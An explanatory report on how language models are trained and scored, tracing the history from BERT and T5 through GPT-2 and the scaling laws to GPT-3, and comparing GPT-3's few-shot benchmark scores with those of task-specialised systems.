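# Scaling general-purpose language and vision-language models: what GPT-3 showed against task-specialised systems, and what larger models have done since

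## How language models are trained, adapted to tasks and scored

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Language models now answer questions, translate and write software. For most of the field's history, researchers built a separate system for each of these tasks. Since 2018, AI developers have instead trained larger and larger general models, first on text and later on images as well, and used one model for many tasks.

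The best-known evidence for this approach is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). Given only a few examples of a task, GPT-3 beat some systems trained for that task alone but lost to most. Later models are far more capable. Whether general models have overtaken specialised ones, and whether size is the reason, depends a good deal on how one defines "specialised" and measures performance.

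### Predicting the next token

Before training, software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Greene (2026) describes the process in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model's internal numbers start out random. At each position in a stretch of real text, the model gives every possible token a probability of coming next, using only the tokens before it. The training software measures how poorly these probabilities predicted the actual next tokens, adjusts the internal numbers to make the real text more probable, and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that actually comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub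 Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this simple process.

The measure of how poor the predictions were is the loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Lower is better. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model which has seen "The" predicts the rest with these made-up probabilities:

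| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| boiling | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The three logs add up to 5.99, so the loss is about 2.00. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 7.4. On average, the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step, though "kettle" was much harder to predict than "is". A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.04, 0.60 and 0.50, for a loss of 1.47 and a perplexity of 4.4. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, while a model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,000.

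The same sum also measures compression. Greene explains that, with logarithms to base 2, it gives the smallest number of bits that could store the text for a reader who has the same model. The three words would take about 8.6 bits with the first model above and about 6.4 with the better one. This is why researchers sometimes call a language model a compressor.

Losses are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, and that text has to be "held out", meaning absent from training, or a model could score well by memorising it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss (under its other name, log-perplexity) of 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed held-out set taken from its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points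 out that different tokenizers and training data produce different scores, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also objects that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. Loss also doesn't count the tasks a model can solve, although Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance that users perceive.

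### Parameters and training compute

The internal numbers that training sets are the model's parameters, and their count is what people mean by the size of a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in one training run, and a simple rule gives a good estimate of it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Brown and colleagues get the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would take a machine performing a million billion operations a second about ten years. The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts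 for less than a tenth of the total. It also assumes a "dense" model, one that uses every parameter on every token.

The compute needed to train a model depends on both its size and the amount of text it is trained on, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a small one on a lot. The GPT-3 team also trained a version with 2.7 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from Facebook. The two took about the same compute to train because RoBERTa-Large was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

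### Two ways to get a task done

A newly pretrained model only continues text. If someone types an English sentence, the most likely continuation is more English, even if the person wanted a French translation. There are two main ways to get the model to translate instead.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, which changes its parameters. In this report, the training data are usually labelled examples of one task. For English-to-French translation, a developer collects English sentences with correct French translations, has the model predict the French, and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and each new task needs its own set.

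In-context learning leaves the parameters alone. The user puts instructions or examples in the prompt, the text that the model is to continue, and the model carries on from there. A test with no worked example is zero-shot, a test with one is one-shot, and a test with several is few-shot. For GPT-3 "several" typically meant 10 to 100, because its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens. Here is how someone might ask for the French of "the last train" in each setting:

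| Method | What the model gets | Do its parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of English–French pairs during training, then "the last train" | Yes |
| Few-shot | "Translate English to French. a red bicycle = un vélo rouge; the open window = la fenêtre ouverte;" and more such pairs, then "the last train =" | No |
| One-shot | "Translate English to French. a red bicycle = un vélo rouge; the last train =" | No |
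| Zero-shot | "Translate English to French. the last train =" | No |

One reason a prompt can replace a training set is that ordinary text contains many passages in which a pattern repeats, such as a list of words with their translations. To predict such passages well, a model has to pick up the pattern partway through. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its pretraining data.

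GPT-3's translation results show how far a model can fall behind specialised systems when it has no training set for the task. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely their words and short phrases match those of a human translation. From English to French, GPT-3 scored 25.2 with no examples in the prompt, 28.3 with one and 32.6 with 64, while the best system trained on translated sentence pairs scored 45.6. From Romanian to English, GPT-3 scored 39.5 with 64 examples, almost matching the 39.9 of a system that was pretrained and then fine-tuned on 608,000 sentence pairs. GPT-3's training text was 93% English by word count, which probably explains why it translated into English so much better than out of it.

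The GPT-3 team did not fine-tune GPT-3, so each of these comparisons is between GPT-3, working from a prompt, and a different model that had training data for the task. It is therefore impossible to tell from them how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the model.

A fine-tuned model can still be general-purpose. Developers now routinely fine-tune their general models on a broad mix of tasks, then apply reinforcement learning, in which software or people score the model's attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and these later stages let it access that knowledge.

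### Benchmarks and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers and an agreed scoring method. Many use accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the model may not have to write anything. GPT-3's testers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, usually after correcting for their length. For short written answers, "exact match" gives credit only for the expected wording, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the expected answer is "early spring 1941" and a model writes "spring 1941", it scores 0 on exact match. Its F1 score is 0.8, which combines the share of its words that were correct (two of two) with the share of the expected words that it supplied (two of three).

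The state-of-the-art score is the best result reported so far on a benchmark. Different systems usually hold the top score on different benchmarks, so a general model compared with "the state of the art" on twenty benchmarks may be up against twenty different systems. This is a hard test, and a model can fall short of it and still be useful. The comparison can also be slightly uneven. Some benchmarks keep their test questions private and score entries on their own servers, where GPT-3 was often too large to run. In those cases Brown and colleagues mostly reported its score on the development set, a separate batch of questions that researchers use while building a system.

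A high score may also be weaker evidence of the underlying skill than it seems, especially for fine-tuned systems. Suppose a benchmark tests whether one sentence contradicts another. Its makers paid people to write the contradicting sentences, and many of them used words like "nobody" and "never". A model fine-tuned on thousands of these pairs can learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction and hardly compare the two sentences. This also works on the test questions, because the same people wrote them. Researchers call such a giveaway a spurious cue.

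Narrow test data can mislead even when it contains no shortcut that a model could exploit. A system fine-tuned on news articles and tested on other news articles may score very well on translation but still translate medical leaflets badly, a weakness that cannot be detected from its benchmark score.

Brown and colleagues argue that the danger of a model learning a dataset's quirks grows with the flexibility of the model and the narrowness of the data, so fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a small dataset is risky. Even a human-level score, they write, "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". This argument supports their case for doing without fine-tuning, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that sees a few dozen examples in a prompt has much less chance to pick up a dataset's quirks, although it could still have learned a cue that is common across the web.

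Prompted models have a different problem, contamination, which is the presence of test questions in their training data. The GPT-3 team tried to remove these overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. A fine-tuned system can also be the better choice even if its benchmark score is inflated. If it leads a prompted model by 20 points, it could lose half of that lead on new material and still be ahead. Narrow skill may also be enough for a user whose material closely resembles the benchmark's.

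### What makes a system specialised

There are at least four ways to specialise a system for a task or field, and builders often combine them:

- Architecture, the design of the model itself. Earlier language systems often took general-purpose representations of words and fed them into a network designed for one task.
- Pretraining data. A developer might pretrain a model largely on financial documents. A close relative is to keep ordinary text but choose which parts of it the model must predict, as the makers of one version of Google's T5 model did to prepare it for answering questions.
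- Fine-tuning on labelled examples of the task, as with the translation system above.
- The software around the model. A system called RAG looks up relevant passages in an index of 21 million documents before it answers a question.

Whether general models beat specialised ones therefore depends on whether "specialised" refers to a model's architecture or to its fine-tuning. By 2018 researchers were fine-tuning pretrained models directly, without a separate architecture for each task, so general architectures had largely replaced task-specific ones before GPT-3 existed. But fine-tuned models still held most of the records in 2020. T5, for example, has a general architecture, but it becomes a specialised system in the second sense once someone fine-tunes it to answer trivia questions.

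On TriviaQA, a benchmark of such questions, the fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 50.1%. The version with pretraining tailored to questions scored 60.5%, and RAG, which used both fine-tuning and a document index, scored 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 71.2% using examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning or documents to consult. All three specialised systems beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose questions tend to concern fine details from Wikipedia.

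Even GPT-3's win over T5 on TriviaQA can't be credited to generality alone, because GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters and used roughly ten times the training compute. The software around a model can also make such comparisons less clear. If a hospital connected a general model to a search tool for medical records and the combination outperformed a model trained on medical text, supporters of either approach could claim the result, because the model's parameters would be general but the system the doctors used would be specialised.

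## 2018 to 2020: the case for larger models and the making of GPT-3

### From word vectors to fine-tuned models

In the mid-2010s, researchers mostly reused word vectors from one language task to the next. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Researchers fed the vectors into a network designed for one task and trained it on labelled examples. "Bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", so the task network had to be trained to distinguish the two meanings. ELMo, a 2018 system with about 94 million parameters, computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it, but it still needed a task-specific network on top.

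OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, did not use that network. Its developers fine-tuned the whole pretrained model on each task instead. Google did the same with BERT later that year and set records on eleven language tasks. Both models, and all the later ones in this section, are Transformers, a network design from 2017 built around attention.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding most of a random 15% of the tokens and training the model to fill the gaps. Given "The ___ is boiling", BERT can use "boiling" to guess "kettle". A GPT model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it has to guess from "The" alone.

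To apply BERT to a task, a developer adds a small output layer and trains all the parameters on labelled examples, producing a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. This training took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with training sets of 2,500 to 392,000 examples, the larger version of BERT averaged 82.1. GPT averaged 75.1, and the best systems before it averaged 74.0.

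Size helped even where labelled examples were scarce. One GLUE task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, has only about 3,600 labelled examples, yet accuracy rose from 79.8% with a 3-layer BERT to 87.8% with a 24-layer one. Devlin and colleagues believed this was the first convincing evidence that very large models help on very small tasks, provided they have had enough pretraining.

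BERT's developers also trained a left-to-right version on the same data. It was 77.5% accurate on the sentence-pair task, against 86.5% for the most similar version that could use the words on both sides. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to get tasks done by prompting, because a model that continues a text can use only the words that come before the one it is predicting.

Google's T5, from October 2019, treated every task as producing output text from input text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They put a short label such as "translate English to German:" in front of each input and trained the model to write the answer. The label resembles a prompt, but it works because the model was trained on many inputs with that label and their correct answers.

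The T5 team asked what a developer should do with four times as much compute. They started from a model with 220 million parameters that scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE:

| Use of four times the compute | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Train the same model for four times as long | 74.7 |
| Double the model's size and train for twice as long | 77.2 |
| Make the model four times as large | 78.0 |
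| Train four separate models and average their predictions | 71.7 |

In the T5 experiments, averaging the outputs of four models did best on summarisation and on two of the three translation tasks, so a larger model was not always the best use of compute. Still, either more training or more parameters improved the score on every task tested. The final T5 models ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters and were pretrained on about a trillion tokens.

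Another experiment by Raffel and colleagues went against the idea of one model for everything, at least at this size. A single model trained on a mixture of all the tasks scored 67.3 on SuperGLUE, about four points below the models that they had pretrained and then fine-tuned. On English-to-French translation, it scored 36.3 BLEU, compared with 39.8 for the fine-tuned approach. The mixed model did worse even though the researchers let it use whichever saved version from its training run did best on each task.

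Meanwhile the largest models kept growing:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 2018 | about 110 million |
| BERT-Large | Google | 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion |

That is an increase of about 150 times in two years.

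### GPT-2 without fine-tuning

GPT-2 was the main test of prompting before GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that AI systems were brittle because they were trained on single tasks. They also suspected that a large enough language model would learn tasks by itself, since people demonstrate tasks in ordinary writing. For example, a web page might quote a French saying and then translate it.

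Researchers at OpenAI built a dataset called WebText from about 8 million web pages. To filter out gibberish, they kept only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. They trained models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them without fine-tuning.

At predicting text, the largest model was excellent. It beat the previous records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, though it had not trained on any of them. On other tasks it was much weaker:

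| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions, exact match) | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |
| Questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA, F1) | 55 | nearly 89 for a system based on BERT |
| English-to-French translation (BLEU) | 5 | slightly more for word-by-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated pairs |
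| Summarising news articles (average ROUGE, a measure of word overlap) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |

The CoQA result was the most encouraging. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without the 127,000 training questions those systems had used. But it often relied on crude methods, such as answering "who" questions with a name from the passage. Natural Questions is hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, scored 14 out of 100 under the same conditions, or 17 counting three that the paper says he should have got.

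Some of these tests would not be called zero-shot today. For Natural Questions and translation, Radford and colleagues put example pairs in the prompt to show the model what they wanted. For summaries they added "TL;DR:", which people online write before a short version of a long text. Removing this hint lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points, so the model was responding to it.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2's reading, translation, question answering and summarisation as "rudimentary", and the GPT-2 paper called the model's performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able". Brown and colleagues note that by the time of GPT-3, GPT-2's CoQA score was more than 35 points behind the record. GPT-2's results gave researchers in 2019 little reason to think that prompting would soon compete with fine-tuning.

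GPT-2's improvement with size was more encouraging. The smallest of its four models answered no more than 1% of Natural Questions correctly, while the largest, with about 13 times the parameters, scored at least four times as high. Results on the other tasks generally rose with size as well. If that continued, prompting might start to work at some larger size, but these results could not show how large.

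### Scaling laws

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a way to estimate the benefit of a larger model before training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers on an extended version of WebText and measured each model's loss on held-out text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

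The loss followed a power law, meaning that each multiplication of the input by a fixed factor divides the loss by another fixed factor. There is one formula each for parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C):

| Limiting factor | Fitted formula for the loss, L | Change in loss with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
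| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

N leaves out the parameters that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trend is much cleaner without them. C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine completes in a day at a million billion operations a second. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how fast the loss falls.

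Each formula applies only when the other factors are not limiting the model's performance. If a developer keeps adding parameters without adding text, the gains will shrink and the model will eventually start to memorise its training data. The compute formula assumes the developer has chosen the best model size for the budget.

With an exponent of 0.050, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The formula gives a loss of 2.37 at 10 petaflop/s-days, 2.11 at 100 and 1.88 at 1,000. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 10.7, 8.3 and 6.6, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

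Although these returns diminish steeply, the paper became an argument for larger models because the returns were predictable. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end. A developer could train some small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a model trained with a thousand times more compute.

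The details of the design also mattered surprisingly little. A very wide six-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48-layer shape. A model that did better on WebText also did better by a similar amount on books and Wikipedia, so the gains weren't limited to one dataset.

The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. Large models learn more from each token, so it was better to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could than to train a small one to its limit. This advice shaped GPT-3, although later experiments showed that such models needed far more data.

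The formulas let the loss approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every word a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the curve must flatten somewhere, but they couldn't say where. The formulas also don't predict which tasks a model can do. An 11% lower loss might mean that a model can now do arithmetic, or only that it has become slightly better at predicting commas.

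Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly with scale, because it depends on a model having absorbed many skills in its parameters, and the loss seemed to track performance on many tasks. They built GPT-3 to test this.

### The argument over scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a well-known short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, had already argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation usually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

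In each of his examples, systems that relied on computation or learning overtook systems built on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, most researchers tried to program in an understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical systems beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, using much more computation. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

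Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers keep building in knowledge because it helps at first and they find it satisfying. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it perform better. The built-in knowledge can even hold a method back by complicating it. Raffel and colleagues cited the essay as a reason to test scaling in T5.

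The essay's case for general methods that benefit from computation is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how to build a language model. It doesn't discuss GPT-2 or compare prompting with fine-tuning. BERT and T5 also fit that description, so someone could accept the essay and still expect a larger, fine-tuned T5 to beat any prompted model. The essay also draws on well-known successes and doesn't count the cases where more computation failed to help.

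*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) made the opposing case in April 2020, a month before GPT-3. It argued, on empirical and conceptual grounds, that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

The empirical reason was diminishing returns. Their main example was LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of passages chosen so that people need the whole passage to guess it. GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG scored within a few points of one another, and none got above 68%, even though the largest had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest.

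The conceptual reason was that text leaves out much of what gives language its meaning. Bisk and colleagues describe five "world scopes", each wider than the last: a single curated collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, physical action, and social life. Most language research was at the second. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but someone who has handled all three also knows that an orange weighs and feels much like a baseball, yet has a peel, squashes and can be eaten, like a banana. They expected models to need other kinds of training, such as learning from images, to acquire what text leaves out.

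Brown and colleagues soon rebutted the empirical argument from Bisk's team, reporting that GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA with no examples in its prompt. Radford and colleagues had also warned in the GPT-2 paper that the plateau might come partly from the way the test was set. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could continue the passage but couldn't end it, because nothing in the test indicated that the model had to produce a final word. When they filtered out common words that rarely end a sentence, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 53% to 63% with no change to the model. That gain was larger than the difference between GPT-2 and a model 11 times its size, so LAMBADA was a poor test of the limits of scale.

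The conceptual argument is harder to test, because a LAMBADA score can't show whether a model knows what an orange feels like. But people have written a great deal about how things feel, what they weigh and how they break, and in 2020 nobody knew how much of this a larger model could learn from text. The argument is also compatible with Sutton's, since Bisk and colleagues wanted models to have richer experience to learn from and did not want to return to hand-written rules. A very large network trained on video and robot movements would have suited both sides.

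### How OpenAI built GPT-3

GPT-3 uses almost the same design as GPT-2. The main change is that some layers relate each token to only a limited set of the others, which saves computation. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest, which has 96 layers, compared with 12 in the smallest, and ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG.

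All eight models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2's, and were trained on 300 billion tokens. This isolated the effect of size fairly well, because a difference in scores could not come from one model being trained on more text than another.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text collected between 2016 and 2019. It kept pages that resembled text it already considered good, which left 570 gigabytes, and removed documents that were near-copies of others. It then added four smaller collections:

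| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Average times the model saw each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI did not sample the datasets in proportion to their size. WebText2 made up less than 4% of the tokens but 22% of the training, because OpenAI thought it better written than the average web page. As a result, the model trained on some text about three times, and might memorise parts of it, but trained on less than half of Common Crawl. The results therefore depend on choices about data quality as well as on size. The team also had to drop four language-modelling benchmarks built from Wikipedia articles, because Wikipedia was in the training data.

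Training the largest model took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,630 petaflop/s-days, compared with roughly 50 for the version with 2.7 billion parameters. By Kaplan's exponent, that increase should lower the loss by about 19%. OpenAI was using some 70 times as much compute for a fairly modest improvement in prediction, hoping for a larger improvement at tasks.

The influence of the scaling laws is clearest in the ratio of training text to parameters. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 90 for the largest version of T5.

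### How the team tested it

The test procedure had to let one unchanged model attempt dozens of different tasks. In the few-shot setting, it worked like this:

1. For each test question, software picked a number of examples, K, at random from the task's training set.
2. The software wrote out the examples with their answers, one after another, and put the test question at the end with its answer missing. Some tasks also had an instruction in plain English at the start.
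3. The model read the whole prompt and gave probabilities for what came next.
4. The software turned those probabilities into an answer and marked it.
5. The next question started from a fresh prompt with newly drawn examples.

LAMBADA has no labelled training set, so the team took examples from its development set. The original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, has only one set of questions, so the team took examples from that set.

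For multiple-choice questions, the model didn't pick a letter. The software attached each possible answer to the prompt in turn and checked how probable the model found it. A simple comparison would favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb from the air, and the model gives these made-up probabilities:

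| Answer | Probability of each token | Whole answer | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.10, then 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

"Oxygen" has the higher total probability, but "carbon dioxide" has the higher average probability per token. Because probabilities multiply, the average is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.30. Most of the multiple-choice tasks used this correction.

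Three benchmarks, two of science questions and one of school reading tests, used another scoring method, which corrected for words that are likely answers to almost anything. Asked what captures sunlight in a leaf, a model might give "water" a probability of 0.06 and "chlorophyll" 0.04, simply because "water" is a common word. So the software divided each probability by that of the same answer after the word "Answer:" with no question before it. If the probabilities without the question were 0.01 for "water" and 0.0001 for "chlorophyll", the scores would be 6 and 400, and the software would pick "chlorophyll".

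For yes-or-no tasks, the team gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, then scored them the same way. When the model had to write its own answer, as in translation, the software kept the four most promising partial answers at each step and returned the best complete one.

The tests only ran the model forwards, without the training step that works backwards from each error to calculate an adjustment for every parameter. The parameters therefore stayed the same, and the model retained nothing from a question after answering it.

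The team did use some labelled data outside the prompt. When a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried several values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. They also chose the "Answer:" correction because it improved development scores. Fine-tuning needs far more labelled data than this, but a person with only 20 labelled examples could not have chosen these settings as carefully.

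### What changed with size

The loss fell almost exactly as the scaling laws had predicted. Brown and colleagues plotted it against training compute for the eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law must flatten eventually, but it continued for two more orders of magnitude beyond Kaplan's data, up to the 175-billion-parameter model, with at most a slight departure from the line.

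To see whether performance on tasks had improved too, the team averaged the scores on 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size. The few-shot average rose faster, so larger models benefited more from examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues took this to mean that larger models are better at in-context learning. If size had only given the models more knowledge, one might have expected the two averages to rise at about the same rate.

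A simple puzzle shows the effect more directly. The model has to remove stray symbols from a word, for example turning "t.r/a!i-n" into "train". Each added example helped larger models much more than small ones, and describing the task in words also helped. This exact puzzle is unlikely to appear in the training data, so the model has to get at least part of the task from the prompt.

Results on LAMBADA suggest that some of the benefit comes from learning what form the answer should take. In the few-shot version, the team put a blank at the end of each passage, and the examples showed that exactly one word was missing. This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. It seems that only the large model could interpret the unfamiliar layout. Inferring the form of an answer is useful but different from learning a new skill, and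 an average over 42 benchmarks does not separate the two.

The average has other weaknesses. A random guess is right half the time on a two-way choice and a quarter of the time on a four-way one, so a point of accuracy doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark. Brown and colleagues warn that the combined curve is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". Seven of the eight models also have 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the curve above that size depends on a single training run.

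## May 2020: GPT-3's scores against systems trained for each task

Most of the systems GPT-3 was compared with in May 2020 had been trained on thousands of labelled examples for each task, while GPT-3 had at most a hundred in its prompt. It scored higher than the best of them on a few benchmarks, slightly lower on a few others and lower still on the rest, often by a wide margin.

### The scores side by side

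The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best earlier scores that Brown and colleagues list. Rows are ordered from GPT-3's largest lead to its largest deficit. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the scores for CoQA, DROP, QuAC and SQuAD 2.0 are F1. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tasks. The rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Best earlier score | Difference | System that held it |
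|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 | +4.2 | Phrase-based translation system from 2014 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.8 | 79.4 | +3.4 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.2 | 68.0 | +3.2 | RAG: fine-tuned, with document search |
| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 | +0.4 | Translation system from 2016 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 | −0.4 | Pretrained model fine-tuned on translated pairs |
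| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.6 | 90.1 | −1.5 | Fine-tuned language model |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 41.5 | 45.5 | −4.0 | RAG |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's last sentence) | 87.7 | 91.8 | −4.1 | Fine-tuned BERT |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 85.0 | 90.7 | −5.7 | Fine-tuned model |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.3 | 85.6 | −6.3 | Model fine-tuned on several tasks |
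| Winogrande (harder pronoun questions) | 77.7 | 84.6 | −6.9 | Fine-tuned T5 |
| ANLI, round 3 (does one text follow from another?) | 40.2 | 48.3 | −8.1 | Fine-tuned model |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 | −11.5 | System trained on translated pairs |
| English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 | −13.0 | System trained on translated pairs |
| Natural Questions (details from Wikipedia) | 29.9 | 44.5 | −14.6 | RAG |
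| ANLI, round 2 | 34.0 | 50.7 | −16.7 | Fine-tuned model |
| SuperGLUE | 71.8 | 89.0 | −17.2 | Fine-tuned T5 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 | −17.5 | Pretrained model fine-tuned on translated pairs |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 65.4 | 87.2 | −21.8 | Model fine-tuned on many question sets |
| ARC, easy set (school science exams) | 70.1 | 92.0 | −21.9 | The same model as for OpenBookQA |
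| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 93.0 | −23.2 | Fine-tuned model |
| ARC, challenge set | 51.5 | 78.5 | −27.0 | The same model as for OpenBookQA |
| QuAC (a student questions a teacher about a text) | 44.3 | 74.4 | −30.1 | Several models combined |
| RACE, middle school (English exams) | 58.1 | 93.1 | −35.0 | Fine-tuned model from Nvidia's Megatron project |
| ANLI, round 1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | −37.0 | Fine-tuned model |
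| RACE, high school | 46.8 | 90.0 | −43.2 | Fine-tuned model from Nvidia's Megatron project |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 36.5 | 89.1 | −52.6 | Fine-tuned model adapted for numbers |

If a gap of two points or less counts as a near-tie, GPT-3 won on three benchmarks, nearly tied on three and lost on 21, nine of them by more than 20 points. With a five-point threshold, it would have no wins, eight near-ties and 19 losses. The count is only a rough guide, because it depends on the threshold and because some results overlap. Six of the 27 are for translation and three are for rounds of ANLI.

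Two of the three wins are weaker than they look. The French-to-English record belonged to a system older than the Transformer, and Brown and colleagues doubted that either this record or the German-to-English one was the best available. On PIQA, GPT-3's training data included some of the web pages that the question writers had used. TriviaQA is the most convincing win. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, ahead of the 60.5% scored by the best fine-tuned system that answered without looking anything up. With one example, it matched RAG, which could look things up.

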